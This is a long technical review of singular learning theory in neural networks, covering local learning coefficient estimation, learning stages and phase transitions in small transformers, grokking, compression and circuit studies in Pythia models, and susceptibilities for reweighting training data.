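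He also points out that the theory assumes singularities are exact. Consider a loss of u⁴ + 0.0001u². The second term makes the model regular, so its true LLC is 1/2. But that term only dominates when the loss is below about 10⁻⁸, so anyone with far fewer than a hundred million data points would measure something close to 1/4. That measurement would correctly describe how the model behaves with that much data, whereas the infinite-data value would not. Vaintrob expects real networks to have many such approximate singularities.

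His later post, *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it*, analyzes the 256-parameter network whose task is to output zero. The network's output is a sum of standard curves, called Hermite polynomials, and the loss is the sum of their squared sizes. The higher-degree curves are very small, and n data points cannot reveal a curve whose squared size is well below 1/n. Vaintrob calculates that the number of detectable curves therefore grows only as the square of log n, and the estimated LLC grew in the same way in his sampling experiment.

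The post's figure of 64 for the exact coefficient was wrong. A reader and Watanabe told Vaintrob that the true value is much lower, and he accepted the correction but said the basic problem remained. The reader was inclined to agree, but noted that the argument depends on the coefficient growing with network width, which it doesn't do in a two-layer linear network. The correction weakens the example, because the estimate needs less data to reach a lower maximum. Another commenter suggested that a paper by Zhongtian Chen and Murfet already deals with how the estimate depends on such modes. Vaintrob replied that the paper still treats the problem as purely geometric.

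The best counterevidence comes from the deep linear networks. Hitchcock and Hoogland used a million data points for networks with up to 100 million parameters, and the better samplers still came close to the exact coefficients, so the limit can sometimes be reached. But these networks are unusually favourable because, by construction, each independent direction in their matrices has a strength that is either exactly zero or substantial. In Vaintrob's own linear example, the strengths tail off gradually, as they do in the weight matrices of trained models, and he finds that the formula fails badly.

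One alternative is to estimate the volume itself at a chosen tolerance instead of the exponent, as *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) does. Vaintrob would keep the estimator but interpret its result as a heat capacity, a term from physics for how much a system's energy rises with temperature. The three-direction example supports this interpretation, because 0.75 is a poor estimate of the true LLC of 1.5 but a fair measure of how many directions matter at that temperature.

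## Does the coefficient show when a model enters a new stage of learning?

In small models the coefficient does show new stages, at least in hindsight. Researchers estimate the LLC at successive checkpoints and divide training into stages at the points where the curve levels off. Most of these stages match the formation of some structure that researchers can also find by other means. It is less clear whether the stages are phase transitions in Watanabe's sense, partly because people use "phase transition" to mean two different things.

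### Two kinds of phase transition

A Bayesian phase transition happens as the amount of data grows. Suppose a simple solution has a loss higher by 0.001 than a complex one, and an LLC lower by 50. By the free energy formula, the posterior favours the simple solution until

0.001 × n = 50 × log n

which happens at about 670,000 data points. The switch is abrupt. If these are the only two solutions, the complex one's share of the posterior rises from 1% to 99% between roughly 666,000 and 676,000 data points.

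A dynamical transition happens as training steps accumulate. Gradient descent stays near one solution for a while, then moves quickly to another, usually with a sudden drop in loss. With a fixed training set of a million examples, the posterior in the example above gives more weight to the complex solution throughout training, however long gradient descent takes to find it.

There is still reason to expect a connection, because both kinds of transition depend on the same loss landscape and stochastic gradient descent (SGD) behaves somewhat like a sampler. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) describes how, at a constant learning rate, the parameters move towards an optimum and then bounce around it. With the right settings, this bouncing approximates sampling from the posterior.

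Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested the resemblance by training between 10,000 and a million networks per test on a small two-class problem, such as sorting images of handwritten digits into two groups. They counted how often SGD arrived at each function, treating two networks as the same function if both gave the same labels to every test example. They then estimated each function's posterior probability using a theory of very wide networks. Among functions that fit the training data, these probabilities varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude. SGD mostly found functions from the tiny group with the highest probabilities, and within that group its frequencies correlated closely with the posterior. The smaller differences that remained depended on the optimizer and on settings such as batch size.

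This is good evidence about where training ends. But Mingard and colleagues stopped nearly all their runs as soon as the network fitted the training data, and they compared only the results. Their experiments therefore can't show whether SGD passes through solutions in the same order as the posterior would, or at corresponding times.

### A model small enough to check

In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) looked for both kinds of transition in one network. The network has to reproduce six inputs, only one of which is active at a time, after compressing them into two hidden units. It represents each input as an arrow in a plane, and the tips of the arrows tend to form regular polygons. A hexagon represents all six inputs, and a pentagon only five.

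For this model the LLC can be calculated exactly. The pentagon has an LLC of 7 and a loss of 0.069, and the hexagon has an LLC of 8.5 and a loss of 0.048. The hexagon constrains three more parameters than the pentagon: the two coordinates of the arrow for the input that the pentagon neglects, and the bias of that input's output. Each adds 0.5 to the LLC, which accounts for the difference of 1.5.

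The free energy formula predicts that the posterior should switch from pentagon to hexagon at around 600 data points. When Chen and colleagues sampled from the posterior, the switch occurred between 600 and 700 data points. Few experiments in this field test the theory so directly, because in larger networks nobody knows the exact coefficients or can sample the whole posterior.

They also trained the network with SGD, in one experiment from 400 different starting points. The loss plateaued at values corresponding to the known polygons and their variants. Each sudden drop in loss came with a jump in the estimated LLC, a pattern they call "opposing staircases".

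However, they never saw SGD go from the pentagon to the hexagon, the switch that was clearest in the posterior. They conclude that neither kind of transition has to accompany the other. For example, SGD might almost never cross a barrier of high loss between two solutions. They propose a weaker link, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis: whenever SGD jumps from one solution to another, there is some amount of data at which the posterior would make the same switch. Their analysis supports this for most of the jumps they saw and is inconclusive for two.

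The staircases also appear in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards instead of correct answers. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* extends the free energy formula to this setting by replacing the loss with regret, the gap between the best possible expected reward and the agent's. In the experiment, an agent looks for cheese in a grid of squares. The cheese is in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes and can be anywhere in the rest. The agent first learns to wander up and left, then to head for the top-left region while passing through the cheese if it can, and finally to go straight to the cheese. At each change, the regret falls sharply and the estimated LLC rises. The theorem covers an idealized Bayesian learner, so extending it to SGD remains a conjecture here too.

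### Does a sudden drop in loss need a phase transition?

When Timaeus announced its launch in October 2023, a commenter asked whether anyone had shown that phase transitions occur in the training of realistic networks. Many loss curves are S-shaped: they stay flat for a while, fall steeply, and then flatten out again. The commenter thought the induction circuit probably produces such a curve for the more mundane reason that it has several parts, each of little use until the others work.

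A model that multiplies its input by u × v shows how the loss can fall suddenly even when the model has no other minimum to leave. If the correct multiplier is 1 and u and v both start at 0.01, they change slowly at first because the gradient for each is proportional to the other. With training time measured as steps multiplied by the learning rate, the product stays below a tenth of its target for about 3.5 units, then climbs from a tenth to nine tenths in the next 2.2. This is a dynamical transition, because training begins near a saddle point of the loss, but the shape of the loss curve alone is no evidence that the posterior would ever switch.

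Murfet accepted the distinction in his reply. He agreed that the link between the two kinds of transition isn't obvious, and that nobody had yet established Bayesian phase transitions in realistic networks, though he was reasonably confident that they exist. He argued that, with enough data, the only real requirement for a Bayesian transition behind a drop in loss is that the later solution has the higher LLC, so researchers can look for one by estimating the LLC before and after the drop and checking whether it rose.

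That makes the hypothesis testable, but a rise in the LLC is weak evidence for it, because most theories of learning predict that networks move from simple solutions to complicated ones. In larger models, the LLC also sometimes falls.

### Stages in two small transformers

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) estimated the LLC throughout the training of two models. One is the three-million-parameter language model that Murfet described on AXRP. The other has about 50,000 parameters and does a regression task. Its prompt contains noisy input-output pairs that follow a hidden linear rule, and it has to predict the output for a new input.

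They smoothed each LLC curve and placed a stage boundary wherever its slope came close to zero. Then they looked for changes in the model between the boundaries.

| Model | Steps | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 0–900 | Predicts the next token from the current one alone |
| Language | 900–6,500 | Learns common sequences of three or four tokens and begins to use word position |
| Language | 6,500–8,500 | Forms heads that attend to the previous token |
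| Language | 8,500–17,000 | Forms the heads that complete the induction circuit |
| Language | After 17,000 | No significant change found |
| Regression | 0–1,000 | Learns the best prediction that ignores the examples in the prompt |
| Regression | 1,000–40,000 | Learns to use the examples |
| Regression | 40,000–320,000 (two stages) | Many normalization weights shrink to zero, and predictions get worse for unusually large inputs |
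| Regression | After 320,000 | No significant change found |

The stages are fairly reproducible. The researchers trained each model with five random seeds. The language model's first four stages appeared in every run, though in three of the runs the last stage split further. The regression model showed the same five stages in every run. The exact boundaries depend on how often the researchers saved checkpoints, how much they smoothed the curve and how flat they required it to be.

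The researchers chose what to measure after they had found the stage boundaries, so the match between stages and structures is less independent than it may look. Earlier work on induction heads had already identified several of the structures, which partly offsets this problem. But the researchers found no structures that formed in the final stage of each model, and they don't claim to have found all those that formed in the earlier stages.

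The theory also has a gap, because the LLC is defined at a minimum of the loss and a model in the middle of training usually isn't at one. Hoogland and colleagues still got stable estimates by using strong localization, but they consider it an open problem to explain why this works.

The LLC fell while the language model was forming its previous-token heads, and again in the third and fourth stages of the regression model. These falls don't fit the simple account of a Bayesian transition. If a new solution has both a lower loss and a lower LLC, the leading terms of the free energy are lower for it at every amount of data, so there is no critical point at which the posterior would switch to it. In the regression model, the LLC may have fallen because weights were dying, which left the output independent of many of the parameters. Nobody knows why it fell in the language model.

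### Following individual attention heads

In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) measured the LLC of one attention head at a time by letting the sampler move only that head's weights. They used the same kind of two-layer language model and plotted a separate curve for each head.

The curves started out similar and then separated. A standard clustering program, given only the curves, sorted the heads into groups that matched their functions. In the second layer, heads that follow a simple rule, such as induction or matching brackets, ended with lower coefficients than heads that had memorized many common token sequences.

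Wang and colleagues could also change the data they used to measure the loss. Two induction heads had almost the same LLC on ordinary text, but one had a much higher LLC on code. The researchers predicted from this difference that the head specialized in patterns common in code. To test this, they disabled each head in turn and looked for the tokens where the model's predictions worsened most. For the head with the higher LLC on code, these tokens tended to involve punctuation and special characters.

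Their best result is a circuit that nobody had described before. The LLC curves suggested that some heads in the first layer were losing information about simple token sequences partway through training, even though those heads still mattered for predicting sequences at the end of training. The heads had begun to pass information to the second layer, where it helps the model close nested brackets. The team confirmed this by replacing the signal between the two layers and measuring the damage. The curves led them to a structure they might otherwise have missed, but they needed other tools to work out what it did.

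All this relies on having the full record of training. Wang and colleagues write that they couldn't have confidently clustered the heads from the final values alone. They also trust the ranking of the estimates more than their exact values.

### Grokking

Some networks memorize their training examples early, keep failing on new ones for a long time, and then abruptly start getting those right too. Researchers call this grokking. It is an attractive test for the LLC because the training loss is already close to zero when the network's performance on new examples improves.

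Cullen and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 100 random seeds on addition modulo 53, which works like addition on a clock with 53 hours. On average, the LLC rose to a peak and then declined as accuracy on unseen sums rose sharply. They calculated the LLC from the training data alone, yet its curve resembled the validation loss curve.

The LLC falls here because the network replaces a memorized table with a simpler general method. If both fit the training data about equally well, the posterior should give more weight to the general method all along. This doesn't explain why the switch is delayed, which depends on how SGD moves. Cullen and colleagues leave a full theory of the connection to future work.

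Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, also tried to explain the wait. Lakkapragada proposed that the time a network takes to grok depends exponentially on the change in its free energy, much as the speed of a chemical reaction depends exponentially on its activation energy. Of 500 networks trained on the same addition task, 168 grokked. The logarithm of their waiting times varied with the change in free energy, but the scatter was large. Lakkapragada counts the downward slope as support, though the formula as printed gives an upward slope for any positive temperature.

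A second test used 60 copies of the toy model with the polygons. The direction of the trend depended on how the analysis picked out transitions, and Lakkapragada calls the result inconclusive. This may be because the hypothesis uses the wrong energy. Reaction speeds depend on the height of the energy barrier between two states, not on the difference in energy between them. Nobody has a good way to estimate such barriers in a network, so the LLC can't yet predict when a network will grok.

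### Warning or hindsight?

An engineer would want the signal early enough to act before the change. The method Hoogland and colleagues use to find stages can't provide this as it stands, because it smooths a finished curve and needs points on both sides of a plateau to recognize it. In their language model, though, the LLC levelled off at step 6,500, about 2,000 steps before the second-layer induction heads began to form. Someone who already knew the usual sequence could treat that plateau as a warning, but anyone else could conclude only that something was changing.

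The grokking experiments come closest to an early signal, since the LLC peaked before the jump in accuracy on new sums. But the Hessian trace, an older measure of the total curvature of the loss, also peaked before the jump. The two measures diverged only once the network had finished grokking, when the LLC kept falling and the trace began to rise. Cullen and colleagues don't report how long before the jump the peak came in individual runs, or how often a peak appeared without a jump.

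*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) shows how to test an early warning properly. The study trained 30 two-layer transformers with identical settings and different random seeds on an artificial language with repeated passages. The ability to copy from earlier text, which depends on the induction circuit, appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm goes off when a first-layer head starts attending to the previous token, because the induction circuit needs such a head. It came a median of 975 steps before the ability appeared. A rule based on training loss ranked the runs just as accurately, but it gave only 50 steps' notice, when the change was already under way.

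Howe then froze the forecasting rule and applied it to new runs. The rule gave a 300-step window for each run, and the ability appeared inside the window in 10 of 10 runs of a wider model and 9 of 10 runs on a different language. He also trained models that could never learn to copy, to check for false alarms. The simple alarm passed at first, but it went off in all 10 such models trained on a language where the previous token is useful for other reasons. Howe removed the false alarms by also requiring early signs of copying in the model's output.

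The LLC has no comparable record. Howe describes the stages that Hoogland's team found as retrospective, which seems right. But Howe's alarm works only for an ability whose mechanism researchers already understand, whereas the LLC can reveal a change that nobody was looking for. Researchers could combine the two, using the LLC to discover a sequence of stages on a small model and a probe that needs less compute to monitor later runs for the same sequence.

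The LLC adds more to ordinary curves in some cases than in others. In the regression model, two of the four boundaries between stages are clearly visible in the loss, and only one in statistics based on the Hessian. The most useful finding was that in the third and fourth stages, the model kept improving on typical inputs while getting worse on unusually large ones. This didn't show in the overall loss. A benchmark of large inputs would have revealed it easily, but only if someone had thought to make one. In the grokking experiments, by contrast, validation accuracy already shows the important change.

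The estimates also take a lot of compute for such small models. Hoogland and colleagues used about 200 GPU hours on the checkpoints of their language model. For the additional seeds, they used fewer samples, and each run took about two TPU hours.

In a large model, the signal may also miss the changes people care about. Hoogland's team expects only large-scale changes, such as the arrival of in-context learning, to produce clear plateaus. In the 2023 discussion, Murfet worried that if the transitions that matter for alignment are all small, finding them might take a great deal of compute or much more sophisticated methods.

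No published experiment appears to have used the LLC to alter a run in progress. The closest is patterning, which uses susceptibilities to choose the data for a new run. Developers can already adjust a run with much simpler signals. In *Replica Fragmentation and Glassy Dynamics in Parity Learning* (2026), small transformers learn to tell whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones, and some later lose the ability. With the learning rate lowered once a model first reached high accuracy, 79 of 84 runs were still accurate at the end of training, compared with 59 of 84 at a constant rate.

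## What have these measurements shown in models of a billion parameters or more?

The studies of learning stages used models with a few million parameters at most. In models up to a thousand times larger, researchers have checked the geometry against properties measured in other ways. Two studies do this with Pythia, a family of language models that the research group EleutherAI released with checkpoints from throughout training. One compares the LLC with how well a model retains its performance when compressed. The other compares the geometry of individual components with each one's role in a known circuit. A third study groups pieces of text by their susceptibilities, mostly in the smallest Pythia model.

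### Compression as a check on the coefficient

Developers often compress a trained model to make it cheaper to run. A common method is quantization, which rounds every parameter to one of a limited number of values so that each takes fewer bits to store. A model with a low LLC should tolerate coarser rounding, because its parameters can change more without raising the loss much.

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, turn this idea into a formula. Rounding d parameters to a grid with spacing h can move the model anywhere within a small cell of volume h^d. The region of near-optimal parameters has a volume proportional to ε^λ, where ε is the increase in loss that the developer will accept. If the cell may not be larger than the region, the model needs roughly

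bits per parameter = (λ/d) × log₂(1/ε)

For a given tolerance, the precision a model needs should therefore rise in proportion to its LLC. The argument is informal, because a cell can have a small enough volume and still extend outside the region. The paper also proves that a model can be used to compress n data points with an overhead of about λ log n, the same term that appears in the free energy.

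To test the connection, the team used checkpoints between steps 2,000 and 90,000 from Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They rounded the parameters to evenly spaced values, choosing the range that did the least damage. Then they looked for the smallest number of values that kept the increase in loss within 0.5, and estimated the LLC of the same checkpoints.

Checkpoints with a higher LLC needed more values. The relation was nearly linear over much of training, with a straight line accounting for at least 98% of the variation (R² ≥ 0.98). However, each line covers only a selected range of checkpoints.

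A bigger problem is that the LLC and the required precision both rise during training, and any two quantities that rise steadily will correlate. When Urdshals and colleagues plot the required precision against the training step instead of the LLC, the curves look much the same, so their experiment can't show that the LLC adds any information beyond how long the model has trained. A harder test would compare models of the same size and training length that differ in some other way, such as their data, to see whether the LLC predicts which one compresses best.

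Other kinds of damage follow the LLC less closely. Factorization replaces a weight matrix with a product of smaller matrices that keeps only its strongest components. The share of parameters a model has to keep mostly rises with the LLC, but in the 6.9-billion-parameter model it levels off late in training while the LLC keeps rising. Adding random noise gives roughly the expected pattern when the noise is proportional to each parameter's size, but not when every parameter gets the same amount, probably because parameters change size during training. Removing attention heads at random produced loss curves too jagged to compare with the LLC.

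### Could it help a developer decide how far to compress?

At present, a developer who wants to know how far to quantize a model is better off quantizing it and measuring the loss. That takes one pass over some test data for each setting, whereas a single LLC estimate for the largest model took about 3.5 hours on a high-end GPU.

The tolerance in these experiments is also far looser than most developers would accept. A rise of 0.5 in the loss means the model typically gives the correct next token about 40% less probability. By Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law, a rise from 2.0 to 2.5 would undo the benefit of making a model about 20 times larger. However, the curves look similar at the other tolerances the team tried.

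The LLC could be more useful for estimating the most that better methods could compress a model. A company could use this limit to decide whether to fund compression research. Urdshals and colleagues also mention security, since the limit is relevant to how much information a thief would have to copy to steal a particular capability. Researchers could in principle calculate a limit for each capability, because the LLC depends on the data used to measure it.

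This would require accurate absolute values, which nobody has yet. The estimates are in the hundreds, even for models with billions of parameters. With an LLC of 500 and a tolerance of 0.5, the formula gives 500 bits for the entire 6.9-billion-parameter model, about enough to store a short sentence. The formula leaves out constants that would raise this figure, but the paper calls the estimated values unrealistic. It therefore compares only checkpoints of the same model, measured with the same settings.

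### A circuit found without using geometry

Compression treats a model as a whole, whereas Ji, Wang and Sun studied its individual parts in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. They examined all 154 released checkpoints of Pythia-1B and divided the model into 144 components: 128 attention heads and 16 MLPs, the blocks that process each token separately. If a component contributes more to a computation, removing it should change the model's predictions more, and the data should constrain its parameters more tightly. They tested whether these two effects are correlated across components.

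The task was to close nested brackets correctly. A known solution is to keep a list of the open brackets and close the most recent one first. The test strings used four types of bracket, nested up to 16 deep. Where the next token was a closing bracket, the finished model ranked the correct one first only 59.5% of the time. In most of the other cases, it ranked an opening bracket first, which was usually also legal. Among the four closing brackets alone, it ranked the correct one first 86% of the time.

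To identify the circuit, the team set the output of each component to zero to see what harm this did, then restored components to a damaged model until it had recovered 80% of its preference for the correct bracket. These and other tests led them to 26 components in five stages. The first stage encodes the tokens, the second updates the record of open brackets, and the third looks up which type of bracket is due. The last two stages turn that type into a prediction.

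As a check, the researchers removed the part of the components' output that records open brackets, and accuracy fell from 61% to 15%. When they removed randomly chosen parts of the same size, accuracy stayed at around 60%. The comparison with geometry is therefore more independent than in the work of Hoogland's team on stages of learning.

To measure the geometry, Ji, Wang and Sun tested how much the model's predictions change when a component's parameters move. They compared the predictions with those of the unmodified checkpoint instead of with the correct answers. This makes the checkpoint an exact minimum even in the middle of training, which avoids one of the theoretical problems with earlier LLC estimates.

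At the final checkpoint, the LLC estimates of the 144 components had a rank correlation of 0.64 with their causal effects, meaning how much the predictions change when a component's output is set to zero. A correlation of 1 would mean that both measures put the components in the same order, and 0 that the orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.80 among the MLPs and 0.51 among the attention heads.

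On brackets in natural text, the correlation fell to 0.16, and among the heads it was slightly negative. This comparison is weaker because the sample contained only 177 scored brackets, against 5,493 in the artificial strings, and the team had not identified a circuit for natural text. Still, an engineer would care about natural text, and a correlation of 0.16 is too low to help pick out important components.

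The result also depends on the scale used to measure movements of the parameters. In the main comparison, the team scaled each movement to the typical size of the weights in the same matrix. When they used the same absolute scale for all weights, the correlations rose to 0.86 on the artificial strings and 0.56 on natural text. In theory, rescaling parameters doesn't change the LLC, but it does change the estimates.

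### How much of the pattern belongs to the whole model?

To compare changes over time, the team used the Fisher trace, a standard measure of how steeply the loss rises, on average, around the trained parameters. For each component, they correlated changes in the Fisher trace from one checkpoint to the next with changes in the causal effect, after adjusting for the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step. The median correlation across components was 0.51, and 97% of the correlations were positive.

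This correlation does not establish that the Fisher trace shows when a particular component begins to matter, because the Fisher traces of different components follow very similar paths. They fall by a median factor of about nine during training and rise again late. When the researchers replaced each component's causal effect with the median effect across all components, the correlation hardly changed, at 0.50. It was 0.26 when they used the effect of another component chosen at random.

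Most of the pattern is therefore a trend that the whole model shares. The Fisher trace is a reasonable guide to when the model is changing, but a poor one to which component is responsible. It still carries some information about individual components, since for 82% of them the trace matched the component's own causal effect better than it typically matched the effects of others.

The team swapped groups of weights between neighbouring checkpoints to find which weights had caused each change in a component's Fisher trace. The late rise came mainly from earlier parts of the network, which had changed the input that each component received. Changes to a component's own weights would typically have lowered its trace. An engineer could easily misread the rise as a sign that the component itself was learning something, when the cause was probably earlier in the network.

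The paper's gain Fisher, which measures how sensitive the predictions are to turning a component's output slightly up or down, is much more specific. Its changes had a correlation of 0.97 with changes in the component's own causal effect, and only 0.12 with changes in the median effect. Once the team had accounted for the gain Fisher, the Fisher trace added almost nothing. But turning an output down slightly is a mild version of setting it to zero, so we would expect the gain Fisher to track the causal effect closely. It may well be useful, but its success is not evidence for SLT.

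The measure closest to the LLC as the theory defines it counts constrained directions at a high inverse temperature. Changes in this count correlated at 0.40 with changes in the component's own causal effect and at 0.13 with the median effect. For the 26 components of the bracket circuit, the correlation was only 0.09. The paper attributes this to the components gaining influence along directions that the data already constrain. Making a steep direction steeper adds almost nothing to the LLC estimate, so a researcher watching this count could miss a circuit growing stronger after it has formed.

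Fisher traces are also less reliable for redundant components. The eight attention heads in the first layer can partly stand in for one another. At step 32,000, removing all eight lowered the model's preference for the correct bracket by 2.8, while the effects of removing them one at a time added up to less than 0.1. Changes in the sum of their Fisher traces had a correlation of 0.71 with changes in the sum of the separate effects, but only 0.03 with changes in the effect of removing all eight together. Someone using Fisher traces to decide which of these heads to remove might therefore remove too many.

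### The sampler doesn't stay near the checkpoint

The estimator that Lau and colleagues introduced is supposed to explore the neighbourhood of a checkpoint. Ji, Wang and Sun defined that neighbourhood as the region where the model's predictions barely change and its accuracy moves by no more than two percentage points. They ran SGLD for 160 steps at a time, with the reference software's standard settings, on five individual components and on the whole model at four checkpoints, and every run ended outside the neighbourhood.

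The noise is enough to explain this. With a step size of 10⁻⁵, each step adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.003 to every weight, so after 160 steps a weight has typically drifted by about 0.04. In the median case, this drift was three times the typical size of a weight. The localization penalty is too weak to prevent the drift, because even in a very long run it would hold the weights only to within about 0.1 of their starting values.

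At these settings, the loss often ended up below its starting value. When the team sampled the whole final model, the loss fell from 1.38 to 0.81 because the sampler was in effect training the model further on the small set of bracket strings. As a result, at least 21 of the 24 LLC estimates at each setting were negative, which is impossible for a true LLC. In an earlier sweep, the team had given the loss much less weight, and the loss rose to 10.6, about the same as guessing at random among the model's 50,304 tokens.

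Keeping the weights close enough to the checkpoint would require a penalty about 7,000 times stronger, which would overwhelm the loss. The sampler would then draw from a bell curve around the checkpoint, and its samples would contain almost no information about which directions the data constrain. Ji, Wang and Sun therefore drew random movements directly and discarded those that left the neighbourhood.

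It isn't clear how much this affects the compression study by Urdshals and colleagues, which used an adaptive version of SGLD, a penalty three times as strong, and ordinary text instead of brackets. Running the same check on their settings would be worthwhile.

The estimates from the wandering sampler don't measure the local geometry that the theory describes, but they did track the model's growing ability to represent how far back the last open bracket was. The correlation was 0.46 after adjustments, and none of the local measures tracked this ability. However, changes in the estimates between neighbouring checkpoints were almost unrelated to changes in the ability.

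### Plain curvature does most of the work

For the final checkpoint, Ji, Wang and Sun used a more careful sampler that does stay close to it. Its LLC estimates ranked the 144 components in almost exactly the same order as the Fisher trace, with a rank correlation of 0.997 on the artificial strings and 0.999 on natural text.

The formula for a quadratic loss explains why. Each direction contributes ½ × s/(1 + s), where s is proportional to the curvature in that direction. When s is small, this is close to s/2, so the whole estimate is roughly proportional to the total curvature, which the Fisher trace measures. The sampler needed about 3,000 loss evaluations per component, while the Fisher trace needed 32 random probes, each taking several times as long as an evaluation.

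At higher inverse temperatures the two measures separate, and the estimate becomes the count of constrained directions. In Pythia-1B this count kept growing, roughly fourfold for each tenfold increase in the inverse temperature. It would have leveled off if there were a clear division between constrained and free directions. The continued growth is the gradual tailing-off that Vaintrob expected in real networks, and it means the count depends heavily on where the researcher sets the cutoff between the two.

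The team calculated even this count using only the curvatures in different directions, without any sampling. Including the next term in the loss, which grows as the fourth power of distance, would change the estimate by a median of less than 0.1% over the range they tested.

SLT's distinctive feature is that it accounts for directions in which the loss rises more slowly than a quadratic. Accounting for them made almost no practical difference near this model's checkpoints on this task. Fisher information, which engineers already use to decide which parameters to prune, now looks like the better candidate for routine monitoring of single components. But one model and one artificial task are not enough to settle this, and the LLC and curvature did diverge in the grokking experiments.

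### Which pieces of text does a model treat alike?

Susceptibilities link parts of a model to particular data. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) calculated them for 780,000 tokens in context, drawn from 13 kinds of text, including computer code, legal documents and scientific papers. Their main model was Pythia-14M, which has 14 million parameters.

The researchers estimated how each attention head would respond if a given token became slightly more common in its context in the training data. As SGLD moves the parameters around the checkpoint, the loss on that token and the observable that represents the head both fluctuate. The susceptibility measures how closely the two vary together. Each token in context therefore gets one susceptibility per head.

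If two tokens follow their contexts for similar reasons, and the model has learned to use those reasons, their lists should be similar. The researchers linked each token to those with the most similar lists, then searched for clusters with many links inside and few to the outside. They found 510. An AI model suggested a label for each cluster, and the researchers reviewed the labels.

Many clusters depend on how a token is used as well as which token it is. An asterisk falls into one group of clusters when it means multiplication and into another when it marks formatting. The words "will", "must", "should" and "would" share a cluster when they follow the subject of a sentence. For most clusters in a random sample of 30, a single theme described more than 90% of the members.

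Gordon and colleagues compared the clusters with features found by sparse autoencoders, a popular interpretability tool. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (51%) matched a feature. The exact percentage means little, because the features came from a larger model, Pythia-70M, and several features can be active on the same token, whereas each token in context belongs to at most one cluster. But sparse autoencoders use a model's activity and susceptibilities use changes to its parameters, so the overlap is decent evidence that the clusters aren't just a product of the method.

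The 510 clusters were found in a very small model. To see whether they also appear in larger ones, the team recalculated the susceptibilities in Pythia models with 31 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The same groups of tokens were still much more cohesive than random groups. But when the team searched for clusters from scratch in the larger models, it found only 241 to 358.

A larger model presumably recognizes more patterns than a smaller one, so the method is probably losing detail as models grow. Gordon and colleagues suggest that sampling becomes harder with more parameters and that distances between the lists become noisier. SGLD's problems in Pythia-1B make the first explanation plausible, although Gordon and colleagues used an adaptive version of the sampler. Wang and colleagues have since calculated susceptibilities for a nine-billion-parameter model, but they did so to correct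 its behaviour, not to map its clusters.

### Description without forecasts

All three studies describe models that had already finished training, and none makes a forecast. With the compression data, a researcher could fit the line on checkpoints up to step 30,000, use the LLC to predict how coarsely the model can be rounded at step 90,000, and check whether this is more accurate than a prediction from the step number alone.

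The correlation of 0.51 in the bracket study links changes that happen between the same two checkpoints, so it gives no advance warning. The geometry would have to change first to give one, and the researchers would also need to check for false alarms, as Howe did.

None of the studies tries to steer training either. Gordon and colleagues show which pieces of text Pythia-14M treats alike, but they don't test whether changing the training data changes the model as the susceptibilities imply. They leave that test to work on patterning.

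## How can susceptibilities be turned into changes to the training data?

Patterning uses a table of susceptibilities in reverse to find a new weight for every training example. Wang and Murfet tested this by retraining small models, and the models mostly changed in the intended direction. But the language models trained on reweighted data did worse on ordinary text, and one intervention in a second experiment worked for a different reason than planned.

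### Why the measurement needs no retraining

Suppose a developer replaces a small share h of the training data with a new kind of data. If L(w) is the loss on the old data and L′(w) is the loss on the new data, the loss on the mixture is

L(w) + h × ΔL(w), where ΔL(w) = L′(w) − L(w)

The localized posterior gives each parameter setting w a weight proportional to exp(−nβL(w)), times a factor that keeps w near the checkpoint. Switching to the mixture multiplies this weight by exp(−nβhΔL(w)), which is about 1 − nβhΔL(w) when h is small. This shifts weight toward settings that do relatively well on the new data.

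Now take an observable φ and write ⟨φ⟩ for its average over the posterior. To find the new average, we apply the new weights and divide by their total:

new average ≈ (⟨φ⟩ − nβh⟨φΔL⟩) / (1 − nβh⟨ΔL⟩) ≈ ⟨φ⟩ − nβh(⟨φΔL⟩ − ⟨φ⟩⟨ΔL⟩)

The last bracket is the covariance of φ and ΔL. It is positive when the two tend to be above their averages at the same parameter settings. As h grows from zero, the average of φ therefore changes at a rate of −nβ Cov(φ, ΔL). Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, divide this rate by nβ and call the result the susceptibility:

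χ = (1/nβ) × d⟨φ⟩/dh = −Cov(φ, ΔL)

The covariance depends only on the posterior for the old data, so calculating it doesn't require training on the new data. *Susceptibilities and Patterning* (Elliott and Murfet, 2026) traces the result to the fluctuation–dissipation theorem in physics, which connects how a system responds to a small push with how it fluctuates when left alone.

We can check this on the toy model that multiplies its input by u + v. Let s = u + v, and suppose the best multiplier is 3 for the old examples and 4 for the new ones. If the inputs have an average square of 1, the two losses are (s − 3)² and (s − 4)², so ΔL = 7 − 2s. With weak localization, s has a variance of 1/(2nβ), and its covariance with ΔL is −1/(nβ). The average of s should therefore rise at a rate of exactly 1, which matches the earlier figure of a 0.01 rise for one per cent of new data. The difference u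 − v varies independently of s, so its covariance with ΔL is zero.

For a real network, researchers estimate the covariances from SGLD draws, as Gordon and colleagues did for their clusters. One sampling run covers all the examples, whereas retraining to test them would take a separate run for each. However, the sampling program has to calculate every example's loss at every draw.

The estimates also inherit SGLD's weaknesses. Baker and colleagues write that the effect of the sampler's settings on susceptibilities is poorly understood.

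### From a table of responses to data weights

Baker and colleagues studied the same kind of three-million-parameter language model as Hoogland's team in its work on stages. The model has two layers with eight attention heads each. For each head, they used the loss as the observable but let only that head's weights vary. The average of this observable is closely related to the head's LLC, so the susceptibility roughly measures how the head's LLC would respond if a token became more common in its context.

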